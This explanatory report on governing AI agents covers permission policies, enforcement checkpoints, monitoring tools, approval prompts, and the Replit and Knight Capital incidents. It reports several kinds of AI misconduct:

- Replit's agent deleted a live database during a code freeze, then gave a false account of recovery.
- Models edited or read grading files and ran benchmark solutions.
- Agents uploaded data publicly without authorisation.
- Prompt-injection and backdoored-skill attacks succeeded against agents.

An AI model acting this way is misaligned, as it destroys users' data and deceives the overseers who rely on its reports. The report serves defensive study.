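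In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text. As the agent works, the model can propose changes, such as permission to post to Slack. An attacker may have written the text that prompted a change, so Progent doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Instead, a logic solver checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the current one blocks. If it wouldn't, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker completely controls what the model proposes.

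On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent stayed about as useful. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

These low rates came mainly from the language model writing sensible policies, not from the guarantee about permitted scope. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, which switches that protection off. The first policy, with no later changes, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of changes were expansions. The 1.0% rate was measured on a particular set of attacks. The guarantee covers every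 attack, but it depends on the judgement of whoever approves the expansions.

Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options. If the purchasing agent is tricked this way, it orders from an approved supplier for a permitted amount, so a rule about tool names and arguments would not block this in-scope harm.

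### McCann's two boundaries

The checks in these designs protect the company only if the agent has no way around them. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) generalises this point by distinguishing what a system can do from what its governance covers. The first depends on the system's programming language, tools and connections, and the second on the rules and checks people have written. Different teams usually set these boundaries at different times, so they rarely match.

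For the purchasing agent, payments through the payment service fall inside both boundaries. If the agent also holds a forgotten company card, payments by card fall outside governance, and McCann expects incidents to come from gaps like this. The company may also have a rule against buying shares, although the agent has no access to a broker. McCann calls such rules "theater" because they make coverage look better than it is.

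Adding more rules doesn't reliably close the gap. Each new tool gives the agent new actions and new ways to combine old ones, and the rules' authors have to anticipate them. McCann proposes removing the agent's ability to act directly. Its code can only compute and produce structured requests, and one component decides on each request and carries out those it allows. He calls the result *coterminous governance* and defines it by two conditions:

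- Every effect that the system can produce passes through the governing component.
- The system can still express all the computations it is meant for.

A system could meet the first condition alone by doing nothing. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems about a design of this kind, including proofs that it meets both conditions. The checks add almost no delay, with a median time of 0.23 milliseconds for a governed action and 0.24 milliseconds for an ungoverned one.

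McCann is affiliated with Mashin, Inc., a company in this field, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But the central point doesn't depend on his product. A design that lets the agent act only through a checkpoint supports the claim "there is no other way to pay" better than a list of blocked routes does.

### Predicting a program and checking an action

McCann also uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, to argue that the usual alternatives must fail. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever pay an unapproved supplier. McCann concludes that no filter or monitor can decide in general whether a system's effects will comply with a policy.

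Rice's theorem limits what can be predicted about arbitrary programs, but a system can still check a single action that a program has already proposed. For example, a payment service can look up whether a request names an approved supplier. McCann explains that his design avoids the theorem in this way, by examining each structured request rather than the program that produced it. Google's policy engine and Progent do the same, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer his design to theirs. The difference lies in whether the agent can act without going through the check, which an auditor has to establish for each system.

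McCann says that this kind of governance can't be added to an existing system as an extra layer. Progent gives his claim some support. Users can place it in front of an existing agent without changing the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it then misses any tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by changing a few lines of code. Adding governance later may therefore be enough for an agent with a few known tools, though showing that the list of tools is complete takes work.

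Broad actions pose a harder problem. "Pay this supplier $4,200" is easy to check, but "run this script" could do almost anything. If the checkpoint treats running a script as one action, it has to predict what the script will do, and Rice's theorem applies again. McCann proposes breaking the script's effects into separate requests. He concedes that this would require rebuilding most existing agent frameworks, and that he has not studied how much harder it would make developers' work.

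A checkpoint that covers every action can still make wrong decisions. McCann's own example is an agent whose outgoing emails are filtered for sensitive data, but whose web browser can send data out unchecked. In his design, the browser's requests would also go through the checkpoint. But if the checkpoint only checks whether the agent may use the browser, it will allow the leak. To block it, the checkpoint needs information that the request contains customer data, which CaMeL's labels are designed to provide. McCann accepts that a system built his way enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one, and that people have to judge whether the policy is right.

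In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with a security company, Havenlon, on a specification for approving high-risk actions. Under it, an approval applies to one exact action and works only once. In 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, exactly one attempt succeeded each time, so an agent couldn't use one approval to pay an invoice twice. They state, however, that an approval does not establish that the recorded intent matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, that every action passes through the check, or that the outcome is correct.

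### McCann's case against monitoring

McCann argues that observation is not governance. A monitor can detect only what the system exposes to it, and it reports a violation after it has happened. Once it can block actions, he says, it is a governance boundary rather than a monitor.

This is partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't account for people acting on a monitor's reports. Someone who checks the purchasing agent's orders against stock every evening can't prevent that day's toner orders, but can switch the agent off before it places the next day's.

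McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which a system can act, the chance that at least one of n independent actions falls outside its coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each action has an independent 1% chance of being unmonitored. An agent that does the same routine work every day may never take an unmonitored action, while an attacker who knows about the gap in coverage could make the agent exploit it on its first action. The calculation also counts all unmonitored actions, most of which may be harmless. It would apply equally to a checkpoint with 99% coverage, so it supports complete coverage of any kind.

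Finally, he argues that a separate log can miss events or fall out of date, whereas the checkpoint in his design writes the record as part of carrying out the action. Such a record is better evidence of what the agent requested and what the checkpoint decided, but it doesn't contain the reason for the request.

A separate record can also help, because a payment that bypasses the checkpoint will appear on the bank statement but not in the checkpoint's record. McCann would reply that his design leaves no way around the checkpoint, but the company would still want evidence that the design works as proved. A bank statement with no unexplained payments is some evidence of that.

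### Enforcement that does not depend on what the agent learns

Some agents keep changing after deployment because they store memories and write new skills. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, argue that only enforcement outside the model can keep such an agent within its authority. They also tested two less demanding alternatives, teaching the agent its boundary and testing its behaviour from outside. They disclose that they built the systems their argument favours.

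In one design, an operator writes down what the agent may do, and software computes a short digital fingerprint of that document. Each action goes through a gate that classifies it by its effect, such as changing a test file or reading a password, rather than by the agent's description of it. Only the operator can widen the agent's permissions, by signing a new document, which changes the fingerprint.

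A companion report, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, proves a bound on how often this can fail. Over n checks, the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges an action's effect, the second that something bypasses the gate, and the third that someone forges the fingerprint or signature. The sum does not depend on what the agent has learned, so the agent can learn completely wrong lessons without raising the bound. The theorem does not show that the three terms are small.

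Qin and colleagues therefore tried to measure the first term. They tried to get 32 disguised actions past the gate, using eight kinds of disguise for each of four forbidden effects. A gate that checked only the names of actions let through 75% of them. Searching for forbidden words brought this down to 50%, and working out which file an action would affect brought it down to 25%. A gate that also traced which files the program opened while running let through none. The team chose the disguises itself, so this result doesn't show how well the gate would stop an attacker who tried something new. They also say that nobody knows how to build a reliable gate for agents with an unrestricted range of actions, and that building one is impossible in general.

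Each gate improved on the last because it had better information about what the program did. The best one monitors the program as it runs and stops it, or doesn't, based on its behaviour. This fits the view that restriction and observation depend on each other better than it fits McCann's sharp division between them.

The gate also kept agents from tampering with their own tests, and no forbidden edit went through while it was on. In runs without it, two small models tried to edit the grading file 27% and 31% of the time after being told repeatedly that their code was still failing. On each model's hardest task they did so in all 12 runs, although none of these attempts produced a passing result. On one task, the gate raised one model's honest successes from 9 of 12 runs to all 12. On the hardest tasks, neither model found the real solution with or without the gate.

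### Teaching the boundary

To test whether an agent could simply learn its limits, Qin and colleagues used 14 scenarios in which an agent chooses among actions, some of them forbidden. Three small models first had some of their choices refused. Each model then wrote a general principle from the record of refusals, and consulted it on tasks where the forbidden actions had names it had not seen before. For comparison, some runs used a principle written from records that matched the refusals with the wrong reasons, and others used a principle from a different type of task. The rates at which the models still proposed a forbidden action were:

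| Model | No principle | Own principle | Mismatched reasons | Different type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 28% | 43% |

The principles seemed to help, but principles built on mismatched reasons worked as well or better. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models had become more cautious in general and had not learned the operator's rule. With only seven new tasks per model, even the improvement over using no principle was not statistically significant.

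A further test included permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones. With the true principle, Mistral's violations fell from 86% to 11%, but it also declined 26% of the permitted actions. A general reminder to be careful caused no such refusals. For the other two models, the principle and the reminder had indistinguishable effects. Mistral's results differed in a version with software tasks, where the true principle removed all violations and the mismatched one removed none, so the result depends on the type of task as well as the model.

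Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes of either kind in the test with look-alike actions, with or without a principle. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that the models' existing dispositions explain their behaviour and the operator's rule has no effect. But the test cannot show whether teaching helps a model that already gets everything right. Qin and colleagues also taught the models only through text that the models read before acting. They did not retrain any model, so their results give little evidence about how well training could teach a boundary.

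### Testing behaviour from outside

The other option is to give a model a fixed set of questions and raise an alarm if its answers change. This could help a company whose supplier may replace the model behind a service without changing its name. Qin and colleagues wrote 24 multiple-choice questions about proper conduct and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash three times each. Both models chose the proper answer every time, even with an added instruction that stressed efficiency, so the test could not detect a swap of one model for the other.

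The questions were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, and the proper answer was always option A. Qin and colleagues accept that a harder set might separate these two models. Even then, as they argue, a fixed set of questions can only detect differences in the behaviour it covers. A model could give every proper answer and still act differently when a purchase involves a situation not included in the questions.

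The experiment tested whether a questionnaire can identify a model, which is a narrower task than monitoring an agent's work. If a replacement model starts buying toner that nobody needs, comparing orders with stock will reveal it, even if the new model answers all 24 questions exactly as the old one did.

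## Coding agents: the Replit database deletion and approval prompts

Unlike the purchasing agent, which can only place orders, a coding agent usually has a shell. It can change files, run programs and reach databases, often with all the permissions of the person who started it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no changes.

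### What happened at Replit

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software founders. He was trying out *vibe coding*, in which a user describes an app in plain language and an agent writes it. Replit's platform also runs the finished app and stores its data. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, says the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

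Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Another instruction was to always show proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. But The Register's report, which appears in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), links the eleven warnings to a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people.

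No software enforced the freeze. The agent could write to the database directly, and Replit used the same database for development and for live customer data. Replit later acknowledged this arrangement in a blog post listed by the aggregator PulseAugur. Lemkin's company had assumed that development and live data were separate.

On 18 July Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database. He seems to have noticed the loss when he returned to the project, since he wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database since his last session. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze. The agent confirmed that it had, listed the instructions it had broken, and wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.

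The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says instead that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls the agent's false statement a deception, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may only have lacked the information. Lemkin could have looked it up himself, since according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function and said that it covered database changes.

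The agent's messages are poor evidence of why it deleted the data. It wrote its explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and its claim about recovery was wrong. A model can produce the word "panicked" whatever the cause was. The deletion itself is better supported because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July and called it unacceptable. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, as NDTV reported.

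Lemkin's instructions are harder to verify. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell how clearly he worded the instruction to freeze changes, or whether it was still in the model's context when the agent ran the deletion.

### The constraint that was missing

Masad responded to the deletion by changing what the agent could reach. He wrote that deleting live data from a development session "should never be possible", and Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production (the live system).

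Several narrower permissions could have protected the data. Each would also have blocked some useful work:

| Permission | Would it have prevented the loss? | Work it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read live data but not change it | Yes | Correcting a customer's record, removing test entries, changing the live tables |
| The agent can add and edit records but not delete them | Partly, since it could still overwrite every record with blanks | Removing duplicates, dropping tables that the app no longer uses |
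| The agent can write nothing at all during a freeze | Yes, until the user lifts the freeze | All building, and any test that writes to the database |
| A person must approve each command that deletes data | Only if the person understands the command and refuses it | Work while the user is away |

Read-only access is the simplest of these, but imposing it on a database shared by development and production would have made Replit's agent nearly useless. To build an app, an agent has to add test records, delete them and rearrange tables, and in a shared database it makes these changes to live data. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Once Replit had separated the databases, it could restrict the agent in production without limiting its work in development.

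Replit's documentation page *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy, and users edit the data by hand. If a customer's email address is wrong, for example, the agent can find the record, but the user has to correct it.

The agent can still affect live data in some ways. If it changes the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, and the user approves, Replit makes the same change to the production database the next time the user publishes the app. An app may also keep its data in an outside database and store the connection details among its secrets. Separating Replit's own databases does not protect that outside database. On an older system, a copied app shared a database with the original, and Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only in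 June 2026.

Separate databases also don't enforce a code freeze. On 20 July Lemkin posted that users had no way to enforce one, and reported that the agent broke his new freeze seconds later. By Schneider's criteria a freeze is easy to enforce, because any write during it is a violation that a monitor can detect and block. Replit had no component that did this. It later introduced Plan Mode, which lets a user discuss a project with the agent without changing the code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

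The rollback restored the deleted data. But a rollback works only if the agent cannot delete the saved versions, and it loses any changes made since the last save. It also can't retrieve data that an agent has sent to someone else, so preventing the action matters more for leaks than for deletions.

### Harm without a forbidden step

The Replit deletion was an in-scope harm, because the agent broke an instruction without crossing any boundary that software enforced. In other cases an agent combines steps that are harmless separately. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, describe two that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026:

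- An agent had already retrieved the correct data onto its own machine. It then uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, only because it wanted a web address that its browser tool could cite.
- Several agents were building a spreadsheet and had to use local files only. A fault stopped them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

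Both uploads served the assigned task, so a monitor looking for a harmful goal might have found none. Reading data and posting text to a website are each usually harmless, but together they publish the data. To prevent that, a rule applied to each request separately would have to ban either reading or posting. A checkpoint that tracks where data came from, as CaMeL's does, could ban only the combination.

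*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports milder cases from interviews with developers. One developer had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that agents with full permissions sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, state the general problem formally. Let α be an action the agent proposes. R_S(α) is the result of the authorisation check by the system that receives the action, and I_O is the set of actions that fit the owner's intent. The failure occurs when

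R_S(α) = Valid and α ∉ I_O.

Kaul and colleagues' main example is an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below the limit passes the authorisation check even if the company wanted a manager to approve it, or had suspended refunds for the season. They also mention an agent that makes an irreversible change when an equivalent reversible one is available. They state the condition for cases where an attacker manipulates the agent, but the Replit deletion meets it without an attacker, because the database accepted a command that Lemkin did not want.

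In this condition, software can compute R_S but has no direct access to I_O. Kaul and colleagues propose a framework called AgentBound, in which the owner writes down some expectations in a signed document. Before each action, AgentBound checks that document, the agent's ordinary permissions, and the receiving system's description of what the action changes and whether it can be undone. Each of these can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest verdict applies. AgentBound then issues a signed receipt listing the rule versions it used, so an auditor can recompute the decision later.

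A written rule against irreversible actions during a freeze would have stopped the Replit agent. But AgentBound can check only the expectations that the owner thought to write, and few people would think to forbid uploading a file to get a citation. Some rules also depend on information from the agent. For example, a rule that requires a review whenever the model's confidence is low relies on the model's own confidence figure. Kaul and colleagues list manipulated confidence figures among the threats, but they exclude prompt injection, an obvious way to manipulate those figures, from what AgentBound defends against.

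Limiting total damage requires less foresight. A database could block an agent from deleting more than 20 records an hour, much as trading firms cap the losses their software can run up. But the cap would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 500 duplicates.

### What an agent's log leaves out

People can correct in-scope harm only if they find out about it. An agent's own log may not be enough, because it records that a script ran but not which files the script read or which servers it contacted.

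AgentSpy, the tool that Bühler and colleagues built, records these effects from outside the agent. It works in three steps:

1. It starts the agent in an isolated virtual machine.
2. It records the requests that the agent, and every program the agent starts, make to the operating system, along with their network traffic.
3. It applies fixed rules to the record. The rules flag programs that read passwords or private keys, change files outside the agent's working folder, run from untrusted locations, gain extra privileges, or contact servers that are not on an approved list.

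AgentSight, the earlier tool that joins an agent's log to the operating system's, uses a second model to interpret the combined record. AgentSpy uses no model for this, so the same record always produces the same alerts. In one run, an agent checking citations used a short piece of code to look up seven titles. The agent's log shows a single action, while AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to the citation service.

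Bühler and colleagues tested whether AgentSpy could detect attacks hidden in *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent consults for a particular type of task. They chose one case from each of five categories: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting the machine, installing malware and leaving a backdoor. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these 18 attacks and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

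All four attacks that AgentSpy missed were backdoors. The script changed a setting inside the folder the agent was allowed to work in, and the setting would do harm only if the agent used it later. AgentSpy's rules draw roughly the same boundary as the sandboxes that confine current coding agents, so both miss harmful changes made inside that boundary. A custom rule could catch this backdoor, but someone would first have to recognise that the setting was dangerous for the task. The test also had only one case per category, so catching 14 of 18 attacks is weak evidence of how AgentSpy would perform against others.

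Tests of the finished work can also miss in-scope behaviour. Bühler and colleagues had three models attempt 77 tasks three times each, and found 88 combinations of task and model in which all three attempts passed every test. Two of the researchers inspected AgentSpy's reports on these and judged that in 16 combinations (18%), at least one attempt included activity unrelated to the task. In six, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent read the files that would grade its work. In two, also with that model, it ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

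Someone who checked only the results would have noticed none of this. The label "unrelated" is debatable in places, though. One flagged activity was a web search during a citation check, which many users would consider part of the job. A record of effects also does not show the agent's purpose. When the researchers could not tell why an agent had done something, they checked its own log.

### Asking a person first

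An approval prompt is an enforced constraint in which the harness pauses before an action and runs it only if the user agrees. Lemkin had asked for this by telling the agent to show its changes first, but Replit's software did not enforce it. A person can also judge things that a fixed rule can't, because they know what the task is for. A developer who understands that a command would erase live data can refuse it even if the written permissions allow it.

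Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners use this power. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 on the same topics. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.9% of respondents said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% read its reasoning or logs. Although 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding. One said that nobody could really tell what an agent's helper agents were doing. Another had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

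Respondents mostly decided on requests by a few recognisable features:

| Feature of the request | Response | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads data | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Runs in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Has a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Comes from a tool or vendor they trust | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
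| Deletes files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Gives access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Gives full control of the machine | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb are sensible, but they depend on what the request shows. A developer who would never share sensitive data may still let an agent read a file without knowing that it contains some, and that can be the first step of a leak. Checking whether a request fits the task comes closest to checking intent. In the attacks on skills, however, the request would have appeared to fit, because the script was in the folder that the developer had supplied for the task.

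Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that a developer who denies access to a password file might be rejecting only that action or any approach that requires the password. They suggest that tools should let users specify which they mean.

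### Approval under pressure

Even a well-designed approval prompt works only if someone reads it. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose, which was to work faster.

Time pressure made some people stop checking almost entirely. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes shortened or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined these three causes, so the figure doesn't show how much deadlines contribute.

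Importance had the opposite effect, with 70.1% saying they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. Urgent work is often important too, but the study did not measure what people do when work is both. It relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that they underreported becoming careless.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose a developer receives 200 prompts in a day, two of them for harmful actions, and approves 93%. The 14 refusals could include both harmful requests or neither. To know how well the prompts work, we would need the approval rate for harmful requests.

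In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer, and writing policies in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of the rules in their policies to "ask", which returned the decision to them when the action came up. Across the experiment, a person explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

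Automated review is the main commercial alternative to constant prompts. Anthropic introduced an auto mode for Claude Code partly because users were tired of approving requests. An automated reviewer isn't under deadline pressure, but it can let harmful actions through or block harmless ones. For the developer with 200 requests a day, suppose a reviewer missed one harmful action in ten and blocked one harmless action in a hundred. It would let through a harmful action about every five days and block about two harmless ones a day. Whether that is better than relying on a tired developer depends on how much damage one harmful action can do. Salerno and colleagues cite Michael and Roesner's earlier finding that commercial tools with automated decisions often give users little insight into those decisions or control over them.

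### What the approver needs to see

Organisations also tend to overestimate what they can see. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed general visibility without being able to see and audit every action.

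Even the 49% may be too high, because a company that stores every tool call could believe it audits every action while missing what the agent's scripts do. The survey also found that 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. The article does not name a sponsor for the survey, but a commercial interest may have shaped how it presents the results. The only expert it quotes is an executive at Illumio, a security vendor, who recommends that companies restrict their agents.

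A person who approves a coding agent's actions needs to know what each action will change, whether it can be undone, and whether it fits the task. If the prompt shows only the name of a script, the person has to guess most of this, and people who have to guess many times a day have little reason to read closely. The company can still prove that no action requiring approval ran without it, but this is weak evidence that no harmful action ran.

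Showing more information may not help, since many developers already skip what their tools show them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that tools reserve stronger warnings for irreversible actions. An enforced constraint can also reduce the number of decisions users have to make. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. If the agent can do little damage inside a folder, the user can let it work there and focus on requests to act outside it.

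Replit's publishing step uses approval in this way. The agent can change the development database without asking, but the user must approve those changes before they reach live data. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a copy of the production database before approving. The user can still make the wrong decision. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename, and drops the data in that column if the user does not. The agent may have made the change days earlier, and a user who has not followed its work may not know whether the column was renamed.

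## Automated trading: the Knight Capital loss and the market access rule

Approval prompts don't help a firm whose software sends orders to a stock exchange faster than anyone can read them. Securities regulators faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and since 2011 US brokers have had to place automatic limits between their software and the market. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital, which lacked some of those limits, built up positions in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them.

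Knight's system was conventional software, not an AI agent. It followed fixed code that engineers could read in advance, so the case gives no evidence about how language models behave. The case is relevant because automated actions went wrong faster than people could find the cause, and investigators later identified which limits would have contained the damage.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

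The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, set out its findings on the incident in a 2013 settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each to different exchanges. The customer's order is the *parent order* and the smaller ones are *child orders*. The router has to stop sending child orders once it has filled the parent order.

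The failure developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.
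4. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

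### What Knight's staff could see

Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for handling these emails could have prevented the incident.

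Almost immediately after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account combined positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new one was coming from. Their main monitoring tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

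Knight's technology team then tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In terms of the grades of observability, Knight's staff could see an effect but not its cause. They needed to know the cause to repair SMARS, but they could have disconnected it without knowing. An overseer who sees an agent doing something badly wrong can also disconnect it, and may lose a lot of money by looking for an explanation first.

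### The limits that were missing

Knight did have limits, but none of them could stop this failure:

- Several systems checked orders before they reached SMARS. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.
- A price limit kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and the 212 parent orders were of this kind.
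- Some trading groups had limits on their positions, but these ignored orders that Knight had sent and not yet completed.
- The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool didn't even display the limit, so whoever was watching had to know the figure.

Knight accumulated $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, software that blocked new orders when the 33 Account reached $2 million would have acted within about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies with a similar control, which shut them down automatically at a set loss.

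A check on SMARS's output would also have worked. The rule that child orders may not total more than their parent order is a safety property, like the ban on splitting purchases. A monitor that kept a running total could have enforced it without any information about Power Peg.

### What the market access rule requires

The law already required Knight to have such controls. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that give their customers access. Brokers had to comply with its first parts from July 2011.

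Before an order reaches the market, the broker's financial risk controls must block it if it would exceed credit or capital thresholds, which the broker sets in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because they duplicate earlier orders or because their price or size is outside set limits, either in a single order or over a short period. Further controls must ensure compliance with other regulations.

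The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review how well they work at least once a year. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. The controls have to be "reasonably designed", and the SEC charged Knight over the design of its controls, not over the loss itself.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the market access rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk accidentally used test data for live prices, and in response it fixed only that system. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error in the certificate.

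Knight therefore had evidence about its controls, but not about whether they prevented a stated harm. A claim such as "a software fault cannot give us unwanted positions of more than $50 million" would have led reviewers to examine each system that sent orders, including SMARS.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the rule. The case shows that legally requiring enforced constraints doesn't guarantee that they are in place. For the year before the incident, Knight's regulator, compliance staff and chief executive all had a rule that addressed the danger, but the router still had no adequate check on its output.

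### The European rules

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and specifies many of the controls they must have:

| | US market access rule, as the SEC applied it to Knight | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order | Total credit and capital thresholds, price and size limits, checks for duplicates | Price limits, maximum order value and volume, a maximum number of messages, and automatic shutdown of a strategy after a set number of repeats |
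| Monitoring | The SEC criticised reliance on a tool without automatic alerts | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | The SEC held that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect | The firm must be able to cancel any or all uncompleted orders immediately |
| Records | Written description of controls and procedures | A record of each material software change, who made it and who approved it, and trading logs checked against those of exchanges and brokers |
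| Review | Annual review and certification by the chief executive | Annual self-assessment, which senior management approves |

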